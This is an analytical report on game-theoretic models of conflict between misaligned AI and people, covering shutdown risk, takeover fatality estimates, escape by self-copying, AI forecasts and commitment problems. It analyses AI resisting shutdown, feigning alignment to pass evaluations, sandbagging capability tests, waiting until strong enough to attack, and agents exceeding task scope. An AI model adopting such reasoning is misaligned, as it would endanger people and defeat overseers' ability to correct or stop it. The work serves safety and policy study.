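Saklakov's main calculation treats the risk of shutdown as fixed. But people would shut an AI down more readily if they thought it might attack, which would give it more reason to attack. At a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, an AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning would not attack. If people became alarmed and the risk rose to 10 per cent, a 9 per cent chance of winning would be enough to justify attacking, so the same AI would attack.

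In a second part of the paper, Saklakov models the choice as a game in which people can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, peace cannot be stable, because people who expect an attack will act first. Peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting, people know this, and the AI knows that they know.

Salib and Goldstein are more pessimistic about the starting point. Their prisoner's dilemma assumes present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If a model spends some of its time on its own goals, the company loses part of what it could produce and has strong reason to replace it with a more obedient one. If the model resists, police and eventually armed forces will take the company's side. The AI therefore has reason to disable everyone who might intervene, and both sides have reason to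 attack so thoroughly that the other can't recover and strike back.

Each outcome has a number representing its value to each side. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including retraining an AI. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
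| **AI ignores people** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better in both cases. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace.

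The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters. The order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources the victim would have used, attacks destroy some of what could be gained, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Human resistance directly affects two of these. If people could do enough damage in defending themselves, an unprovoked attack might be worth only 2,500 to the AI, less than the 3,000 it would get from peace.

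That alone would not produce peace. People would still get 5,000 by attacking an AI that left them alone, so they would attack, and an AI that expected this would attack too. For peace to hold, each side must do worse by launching an unprovoked attack than by leaving the other alone. This might be true for people if they relied on AI to run their hospitals and could not switch it off without many deaths. The dependence that makes a threat of shutdown less believable could therefore also give an AI less reason to expect an unprovoked shutdown.

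If an unprovoked attack were worth 2,500 to the attacker, the two sides would be playing an assurance game, in which each prefers peace if it expects peace but attacks if it expects an attack. With these numbers, the AI should keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance that people will attack is below one in three. If people had a reputation for shutting systems down on suspicion, its estimate could rise above that. Salib and Goldstein accept that an assurance game is another way to model the situation. They also mention chicken, in which war between two attackers is the worst outcome for both, so each wants to look too stubborn to back down.

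They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. This is a reasonable way to test a legal reform, but it means their model cannot show that conflict is the likely outcome. Whether an AI would gain more from an unprovoked attack than from peace depends on how much damage people could do, which is what the argument from resistance is about.

One obvious reform would be to give AIs a legal right not to be shut down or deleted, but Salib and Goldstein find this fragile. In their example, companies could still make the AI work mainly for them, leaving 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI would obey because it would get only 1,000 by fighting. But if an unprovoked attack had originally been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, companies would have only 3,999 to divide. They would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient and keep more than 3,000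 themselves to prefer this to ignoring it, which adds up to more than 4,000. The AI might also doubt that people would respect the right for long. These problems don't undermine the conclusion that people should avoid provoking an AI, but a law that forbids shutdown is not a reliable way to do that.

### An AI that can afford to wait

In Saklakov's model an AI attacks immediately or never, because waiting brings a risk of shutdown and no advantage. Saklakov recognises that this changes if the AI is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and a 95 per cent chance in 20 steps. It still faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, and fighting does it no other harm. Attacking now is worth 39.6*r*, complying for ever is worth 50.25*r*, and complying for 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 79.6*r*. This AI would behave well for as long as people could defeat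 it, so they could infer nothing about its plans from its good behaviour.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies to Saklakov that waiting might make an attack unnecessary. An early war would seriously harm an AI that still needed human industry, because fighting would disrupt its supply of complicated parts it could not yet make. The AI would do better to cooperate and use its earnings to build factories away from Earth, for example on Mars. Machines do not need breathable air, and Mars has many of the materials they do need. As more of the AI's chips and power plants moved out of human reach, the risk of shutdown would fall towards zero, and so would the AI's reason to remove the people who could have shut it down.

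In the extended model, the AI in the example would choose after 20 steps whether to attack. If it had moved enough hardware to cut its risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent, it would attack only if its chance of winning was above 92 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, it would leave people alone.

This is a good reason to think that an early attack is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what would come later. Potapov thinks the industrial project might take decades or a century, and people would have to allow it even though it would steadily reduce their power over the AI. They might strike before they lost that power, and Potapov acknowledges this danger when he says that neither side could easily convince the other of its intentions. An AI that was safe on Mars would also have little to fear from people if it decided it wanted the Earth too. The argument therefore works best for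 an AI that cares mostly about its own security.

### People who could build a rival

People might be dangerous to an AI even if they had no weapons and no access to its off switch. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. One of their reasons is that people who have built one such AI could build another. The second AI might be as capable as the first and want the same resources, which would make it a much more serious threat than saboteurs. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this reason. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he expects people to die as a side effect of AIs pursuing their own purposes, which could happen even if people posed no danger.

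People's ability to build a rival AI gives an AI a reason to attack them and does little to deter it. A threat to retaliate works if people can still carry it out after an attack begins. Building an advanced AI takes months in enormous data centres, which an attacker would seize or destroy at the start. So the AI would have most to fear from a rival in peacetime, and it could remove that danger by attacking. Surrendering their weapons would not help people, because they would still know how to build a rival.

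However, the AI would not have to kill everyone to prevent this. Very few people can train a leading model, and an AI that controlled the chip factories and large data centres could stop them while leaving everyone else alone. Better methods might eventually let people train one with far fewer chips, so the AI would have to keep watching, but that might be easy for an AI that already ran the economy.

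The danger of a rival can be added to what an AI gives up by sparing people. In the earlier example, sparing humanity took 0.0001 of what the AI wanted. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that people under its supervision would build a rival, and the rival would take half of its resources, this would add an expected loss of 0.0005, for a total of 0.0006. An AI that would lose 0.002 of its resources by fighting would still spare people. An AI that would lose 0.0005 would have spared them before the danger of a rival was included, but would now attack.

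The argument is weaker if an AI already has powerful AI rivals, because killing people would not get rid of those rivals. The AI might even want people on its side.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, assumes that misaligned AIs end up with effectively all power and considers whom they might kill. Killing many people might raise an AI's chance of taking control or help it keep power it had only partly secured. Failed attempts along the way might also be deadly, particularly if there were many hostile AIs and one of them stood to gain from releasing a pandemic. But an AI that needed human allies for a time might avoid killing.

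Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. These figures leave out cases in which later industrial growth wipes people out. Including those cases and the small chance that an AI actively wants people dead, he puts expected deaths at about half of everyone alive and the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are best read as a rough indication of how he weighs the possibilities.

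He thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble winning without killing them. So strong defences make an attack less likely, but may also make it deadlier. Suppose better defences halved the chance of an attack from 40 per cent to 20, but raised the share of humanity an attack would kill from 25 per cent to 60. Expected deaths would rise from 10 per cent of humanity to 12.

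How much the power to resist added to the death toll of an attack would depend on who held it. If 200 officials controlled the only means of shutting an AI down, it could bribe, imprison or kill them. If any small group with explosives could destroy an important substation, the AI would have reason to see almost everybody as a threat. Dispersed resistance is much harder to defeat, which makes it a better deterrent, but it also puts many more people in danger if deterrence fails.

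Greenblatt adds that a very slight concern for human life would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. Sparing people might make the AI lose, and only an AI that cared a good deal about them would accept that risk. Slight concern might be enough to stop an AI from killing people as a by-product of building factories, since protecting them would take only a tiny fraction of its eventual resources.

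John Clark Levin, who also writes about the risks of AI, replies that Greenblatt underestimates how hard people would fight an AI whose industry was making the planet uninhabitable. In his view, either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore expects an AI to kill very few people or nearly all of them. He thinks an outcome in which billions die and the AI spares the survivors because they are too little trouble to be worth killing is unlikely to last.

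Levin supports this by comparing societies under attack to hospitals in a pandemic. Doctors can keep deaths low while they have enough beds and medicines, but once hospitals are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. Similarly, an army can protect civilians from an enemy that wants to massacre them, but only until the army is beaten. Levin thinks that if an AI broke human defences, little would remain to limit the killing.

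He puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, at 29 per cent. He gives an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If there is a takeover, he expects it to kill about 89 per cent of people. These are personal judgements, and he doesn't derive them from data or a model.

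One would get the 89 per cent figure by counting only the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that the middle group kills half of humanity on average. If Levin calculated it this way, he gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone. Greenblatt thinks such a takeover is possible, which explains much of their disagreement.

Levin is probably right that people would resist if they could see that they were about to die, but they might not see it in time. During a voluntary handover, people could lose control of the economy and the armed forces without any one event provoking them to fight. Those who did notice might surrender, as France did in 1940, if the AI offered to spare them. If it accepted their surrender, the AI would hold power over a large, living and mostly disarmed population, which Levin thinks is very unlikely. It might still kill them before long, but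 that decision would depend on something other than their resistance.

Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would calculate its interests as carefully as it does in these models. He thinks that present systems that defy people are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona, and that a more powerful AI might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. The July incident at OpenAI is some evidence against his view, because the agents seem to have had a fairly coherent aim. But if Levin is right about even some future systems, threats and promises would not restrain those systems, and people would be safe only if they could stop an attack.

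## How quickly could AI outgrow human resistance?

If an AI gains by waiting, people's safety depends partly on how long they remain dangerous to it. Some of the dangers they pose could last much longer than others. An AI might escape its developer's off switch years before it could manage without electricians, or it might stop needing electricians while its developer could still switch it off.

### Weak, moderate and overwhelming power

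Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* sorts AI systems into three ranges by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to, and might need nothing from people. A moderate-power AI, which corresponds very loosely to human-level ability, has some chance of escaping human control but could lose everything in a war, so it has a reason to bargain.

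An AI could reach the middle range without matching people at everything. Even an AI less intelligent than a person could copy itself instantly and work day and night.

Salib and Goldstein classify current AI systems as low-power because people can turn them off immediately. The Hugging Face incident makes this less clear, since OpenAI stopped its agents easily once it knew what they were doing but took nine days to find out. Salib and Goldstein also say that an AI able to persuade people to help it, or to copy itself across the internet, is not really low-power. By that standard, whether an AI counts as low-power depends partly on how closely people watch it.

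At the other extreme, Goldstein thinks the AI would lose so little by fighting that strategic models would stop applying. He and Salib believe that if the first AI to threaten people were already that strong, giving it legal rights would not affect whether people survived.

### Why the middle range might last

Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to dominate in the short and medium term. To leave this range, an AI would have to be capable of winning a war with almost no risk or losses. It would need weapons that were cheap to make, killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and worked too quickly for anyone to respond. Otherwise, people who were about to lose could still destroy what the AI hoped to capture, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

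The AI would also have to stop gaining from trade with people. It might be better than any technician at repairing servers and still hire one, because it could use the chips needed to control a repair robot for something it valued more. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can grow as an AI becomes more capable, since each hour of chip time is then worth more to the AI.

But this works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without specialised AI chips, so an AI short of chips could trade them food, electricity or medicines. People do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end such a shortage by helping to build fusion reactors, but it would have a reason to get rid of people in the meantime.

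People can also try to keep up with AI's growing power. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off switch could make war unattractive to an AI even if it didn't work every time. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

These are good reasons to think that only an extremely strong AI would have nothing to lose by attacking. They are weaker reasons to expect the middle range to last many years, because AI might pass through even a very wide range quickly. Salib and Goldstein accept that people's economic advantages could disappear within years rather than decades. An AI also wouldn't have to be invulnerable before it attacked, because in the bargaining model it would attack once it expected to lose less from war than from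 sparing people.

### Several windows

Each means of resistance gives people a separate window for bargaining with an AI, because each would fail for a different reason. Ordinary shutdown fails once copies of the AI run on computers its operator does not control. Destroying hardware fails once the AI's compute is in too many places to attack, or too well defended. Refusing to work fails once machines can replace the workers.

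People could lose these means of resistance in any order. If an AI copied itself to thousands of small data centres next year, no company could switch it off, but every copy would still need electricity from power stations that people run. If companies automated the power stations first, the crews would lose their leverage while the AI was still on its developer's computers. Resistance would then depend entirely on people being able and willing to switch the AI off.

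Humans might also regain some of their power to resist. Software that could find hidden copies of an AI would make shutdown effective again, and a breakdown in robot production would make workers harder to replace. But some losses would be hard to reverse, because people who had handed over their power stations might have forgotten how to run them.

### Could an AI get beyond its operator's reach?

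The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests used simplified settings, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

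Success at separate tasks can be a poor guide to whether an AI could escape. If escaping takes five steps, an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success at each step would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would escape 59 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in test results could therefore make escape much more likely. Even with an 8 per cent chance per attempt, an AI that made twenty independent attempts would have about an 80 per cent chance of escaping at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures and stopped it.

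The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. This is evidence that the newer model was more likely to go beyond its instructions, as well as more capable. After breaking into a network, an escaping AI would still have to run there without anyone noticing the extra electricity use or the missing computing capacity.

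Better cyberattacks could also weaken people's control over machines in ways that tests of self-replication don't measure. In early December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described warnings from American government agencies and eight large technology companies about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies and companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz had not yet established the details when he wrote *AI #197*, but he saw the episode as a reminder that AI would gain abilities nobody had planned for. Encryption protects many of the passwords and commands that people use to control computers remotely. If an AI could break it, a remote off switch might fail, though a person standing next to the machine could still unplug it.

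### How quickly are AI systems improving?

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

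Over two years, the time horizon would become 13 times as long if it doubled every 196 days, 64 times as long if it doubled every 4 months, and almost 300 times as long if it doubled every 89 days. The best models have already reached 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable because its current tasks do not test such long work well.

Even a perfect measurement of an AI's time horizon would be hard to turn into a date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Its forecasters now prefer to ask how much AI speeds up programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that AI could replace them at about 20 times normal speed. The extra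 speed would have to rise from 1 to 19 times the normal rate, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, it would take about 33 months. These figures measure progress at writing software and do not measure how well an AI would fight.

### AI that helps to build better AI

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to keep rising. More data and compute have brought fairly predictable improvements, new abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly, and AI might increasingly improve itself. Self-improvement could accelerate progress, because each improvement would help produce the next one sooner.

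Some evidence of this comes from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where METR staff worked from August to October 2026 and studied internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company had made about two years' progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, although there were signs that AI would soon make larger contributions by itself.

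METR is much less certain about the size of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were progressing at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but this figure is also very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow.

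Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes all developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities.

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. On average, they thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence, partly because the polls were quick and informal. Even if each employee were 12 times as productive, the company wouldn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish or compete for the same chips.

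Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

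Other companies also expect AI to speed up their research. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026, and Google's chief executive expected further acceleration over the next twelve months, though both companies were judging their own work.

### When do forecasters expect much stronger AI?

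Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its findings. They all now think there will probably be superhuman AI researchers in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

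This is based on several calculations. One assumes that progress continues at its recent rate and puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Another extrapolates the speed-ups that staff report and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimates. The agreement among these dates is less convincing than it looks because several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company.

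The forecasts have also moved a lot. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. His version of the model put the chance that in November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more at less than 4 per cent. Either the model was seriously wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, but they published quickly and say their new calculations may contain errors.

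Other experts have given much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Beating top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, a higher standard, so the different definitions do not explain the later dates.

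Timing and assumptions explain some of the disagreement. The institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, months before METR's findings. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, and several rivals have supported him, so that assumption may not hold. But the larger disagreement seems to be about whether rapid progress in programming and AI research will quickly spread to everything else.

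Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi advises people to prepare for crucial events in 2027 but also for them to take longer. This seems sensible when respected forecasters' estimates differ by more than twenty years.

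None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of human leverage. A superhuman AI researcher could excel at designing its successor while running entirely in a data centre that people could disconnect. The forecasts still matter because such an AI might soon find ways to escape, fight or build better robots.

### Factories and armed forces

Factories may take longer to change than software. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to be able to continue AI research without people, however slowly, within the next couple of years. She thinks AI's contribution could become more important than people's a couple of years after that, and that within another year people might only hinder the work. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Automating mines, chip factories and power stations would then mainly require deploying AI in enough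 places and building enough robots.

Building enough robots could take a long time. Suppose a robot factory takes one year to design and two years to build. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the project would still take 2.1 years. Advanced AI might also shorten construction by directing workers and machines better. This is one reason *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that the number of robots will eventually double about once a year.

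Sceptics such as Lee can accept that a fully automated economy could grow that fast and still argue that it will take decades to build one, because robots must first become reliable enough. If Lee is right, people might keep some leverage as workers long after losing the ability to switch AI off.

Military automation affects more than one window. If AI controlled military aircraft, soldiers might no longer be able to bomb a data centre, and the same aircraft could defend it. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time people have become a hindrance to producing AI, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient. But governments could give AI control of weapons earlier because they feared that a rival would do so first.

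Public evidence about this is thin. Zvi's *AI #195* lists a partnership between OpenAI and NATO in November 2026, but such an agreement could cover anything from office software to planning air strikes. A better indicator would be how much of an army could still fight with its AI switched off. Armies could test this in exercises, although they would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

The table compares the windows. No forecaster gives a date for the first two, so the last column shows the closest forecasts.

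| Means of resistance | What would close the window | Best current indicator | How far off it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI off | Copies run where the operator cannot reach them | Success on component skills of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, in simplified tests | No direct forecast; Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Destroying its hardware | Compute becomes too dispersed or too well defended | How much compute is in the largest sites, and how far armed forces depend on AI; public figures are poor | No direct forecast; Cotra expects fully automated armed forces well after self-sufficient AI |
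| Refusing to work | Machines can replace the workers | About 19,000 to 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, few of them doing essential work | Self-sufficient AI: probably within 10 years (Cotra); median of 50 years (Lee) |

### An illustration of how leverage could run out

As an illustration, suppose an AI and humanity have even odds of winning a war, and the AI's odds double every 4 months. After almost ten doublings, or about 40 months, the AI's odds would reach 999:1, a 99.9 per cent chance of winning. If they doubled every 12 months instead, it would take about 10 years. No benchmark measures these odds, and nobody knows whether they would double at a steady rate.

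People would lose the larger concessions first. In the earlier example, letting people live took 0.01 per cent of what the AI wanted, freedom another 1 per cent and a decent share of electricity another 10 per cent. If the AI would lose nothing in a war that it won, the most it would concede, as a share of what it wanted, would equal its chance of losing. The table shows when that share would become too small to cover each package.

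| What people would keep | Odds at which the AI would rather fight | Time if the odds double every 4 months | Time if the odds double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, freedom and electricity | About 8:1 | 12 months | 3 years |
| Life and freedom | About 98:1 | 26 months | 6.6 years |
| Life alone | About 10,000:1 | 53 months | 13.3 years |

People would therefore have much less time to secure a good future than to secure their survival. With a doubling time of 4 months, they could lose their claim to a decent share of electricity after a year, but for more than three years after that, the AI would still have a reason to leave them alive.

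If people could always destroy a thousandth of the AI's resources, even while losing, the AI would never reach the last row, because that loss would be ten times what it would give up by letting them live. In this example, a small but lasting ability to do damage protects people's lives better than a large chance of victory that soon disappears.

Faster AI research might shorten these times, but by an unknown amount. If an AI's odds of winning a war doubled every 12 months at the old rate of progress, they would take 10 years to reach 999:1. At twice that rate, they would take 5 years, and at METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, they would take between about 3.3 and 7.7 years. This assumes that the AI's chance of winning rises in step with its benchmark scores. Its chance might rise much more slowly if it lacked robots, or jump if it found a way to disable people's weapons.

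### Why nobody might know that a window had closed

People couldn't be certain that they could delete every copy of an AI until they tried. They would learn little about copies elsewhere from a rehearsal on one company's computers, and a worldwide rehearsal would do enormous damage. They might therefore keep relying on a shutdown plan that had stopped working months earlier.

Some milestones could pass without anyone noticing. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of AI that can just barely carry on AI research without people. Nobody would hand over the research while AI still did it very badly alone, so nobody would see that AI could do it. Similarly, robots might become able to keep a power station running while its human crew was still there. The crew would think the station needed them until they went on strike and it kept running.

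The public also sees new models late. METR's estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. A government relying on public models to judge its bargaining position might be months out of date. Even specialists with better information can be surprised. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

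An AI might also hide what it can do. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. This does not show that ordinary models do the same, but it does show that a model can work out why hiding would be useful. A model that expected people to restrict it if it scored high on a capability test would have a reason to do badly.

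The AI would face similar uncertainty. It might not know whether a remote power station had manual controls, or whether some government had a secret plan to disable its chips. Goldstein also points out that AI systems might make decisions in nanoseconds, and that it is hard to predict how much this would help them in a war. Speed would help greatly in a cyberattack but much less in repairing a turbine.

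This uncertainty might protect people for a while, because a cautious AI would want a margin of safety before it attacked. But it also means people might get no warning, because an AI that found a flaw in their defences could go from a poor chance of winning to a very good one in an afternoon, without any change they could observe.

### How long would a patient AI wait?

Besides growing stronger, an AI that delayed an attack would have more time to plan it. Salib and Goldstein note that the extra planning time helps an attacker that can still expect to strike first, because a better-planned attack does more damage.

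Suppose an AI has decided to take over at some point and cares only about succeeding. Its odds of winning start out even and double every 4 months, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that people will shut it down. Waiting one month would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 54 per cent, which is easily worth a 1 per cent risk. Each further month adds less. After 16 months its chance of winning would be 94 per cent, and another month would no longer be worth the risk. Planning to wait that long would raise its overall chance of success from 50 to about 80 per cent, after allowing for the risk of being shut down first.

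If the risk of shutdown were only 0.1 per cent a month, the AI would wait about 30 months and attack with a more than 99 per cent chance of winning. People who were less likely to shut it down would get 14 more months to discover its plans or improve their defences, but would face a much stronger opponent if they failed.

A high risk of shutdown could lead an AI to attack immediately. A model that its developer retires after a year on average faces a risk of roughly 8 per cent a month. At that level, an AI with an even chance of winning would gain nothing by waiting, because the risk of shutdown would slightly outweigh the improvement in its chances. A faster-growing rival AI could have the same effect, since each month of delay would increase the chance that the rival took over first.

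Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, which would remove the advantage of waiting, but its timing would be important. In the earlier calculation, an AI that faced a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step needed a 51 per cent chance of winning to justify an attack. If people capped its abilities when its chance of winning was 40 per cent, it would have no reason to attack, then or later. But if they announced, when its chance was 50 per cent, that the cap would begin in six months, its chance would rise to about 74 per cent by then, and it would have a reason to attack just before the cap took effect.

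## Would a promise to spare people outlast the power that won it?

An AI that still had something to fear from people might promise to spare them forever. People would have to accept or refuse while they could still fight, but the AI would have to keep its promise after they had lost that ability. If people foresaw that it would then have no reason to keep its word, they might start a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. This is a commitment problem. Barnett saw no good reason to expect one between people and advanced AI.

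### How a power shift spoils a deal

Fearon extends the simple one-round bargaining model to a series of periods during which one side grows stronger. Both sides would do better to split the resources in every period according to the odds of winning a war at the start than to fight. But no higher authority can enforce those terms. Once the rising side is stronger, it can demand a larger share, and the declining side has to agree because a war would now bring it even less.

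This can happen even if neither side deceives the other or misjudges its strength. Fearon argues that the declining side starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and it need not expect an attack. In his example, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait to stop Iraq from dominating the oil market, although Iraq was never going to invade America. People facing an AI could fear both an attack and a peace so bad that it leaves them nothing to eat.

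Goldstein thinks the problem would be especially severe between people and AI, because AI might gain new abilities suddenly. A sudden shift gives the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could develop weapons that would have changed the balance of power.

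### An example with several periods

Suppose the disputed resources yield a pot worth 1 each period. The AI now has an even chance of winning a war. War would destroy a fifth of every pot, and the winner would keep the rest in every period. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period to people. If they wait until the next period, the AI's chance of winning will rise to 99.9 per cent, and the share of each pot they could destroy will fall to a thousandth. From then on, the AI will concede at most 0.002 of each pot.

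Powell shows that the most a rising side can credibly offer is all of the current pot, plus a promise of whatever part of the later pots it could not take by force. Here that comes to 1 now and 0.002 in each later period.

| Later periods | What fighting now is worth to people | Best deal they could believe | Share of each later pot they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.002 | None |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.004 | 0.10 |
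| 5 | 2.4 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

A deal is possible with one later period, because the AI can give people enough in advance, but with two, even the whole current pot is too little. War leaves the AI worse off too, since fighting over three pots is worth 1.2 to each side, while an equal split would give each 1.5. The AI would agree to an equal split, but people would know that it could demand a new split in the next period.

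The result depends on several assumptions, including that people in the example care as much about later periods as about the present one. If the periods went on for ever and people valued each at less than about 60 per cent of the one before, they would take the deal.

The example also assumes that a victory now would be permanent. If people defeated one AI and another developer built its equal a period later, their victory would bring them little more than 0.4, and the deal would be much better than fighting. A preventive war makes sense only if it also stops anyone from building the next AI.

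The pots might not stay the same size either. If AI made the economy grow enormously, 0.002 of a later pot could be worth more than all of a present one. If each later pot were 200 times as large as the pots people would have after winning a war, they would do at least as well with the deal as by fighting, however long the future lasted.

Finally, people can do almost no damage in the later periods. If they could still ruin a fifth of each pot while losing, the AI would concede about 0.2 instead of 0.002, and the deal over three periods would be worth 1.4, more than the 1.2 from fighting. An advance payment would therefore be most useful if people could spend it on something that kept them dangerous, such as manual controls with no network connection.

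### Would people really attack first?

People would probably care more about surviving than about their average share. If defeat meant extinction, fighting now would give them only a 50 per cent chance of survival. In the earlier illustration, sparing humanity took 0.0001 of what the AI wanted, so an AI that would concede 0.002 would still have a reason to leave them alive. People who cared only about survival should then take the deal, although it would leave them poor. But if they expected the AI's maximum concession to fall below 0.0001, the deal would lead to their deaths and they should fight. In either case, the AI's promise would not affect its later choice, and people would survive only if they could still do enough damage.

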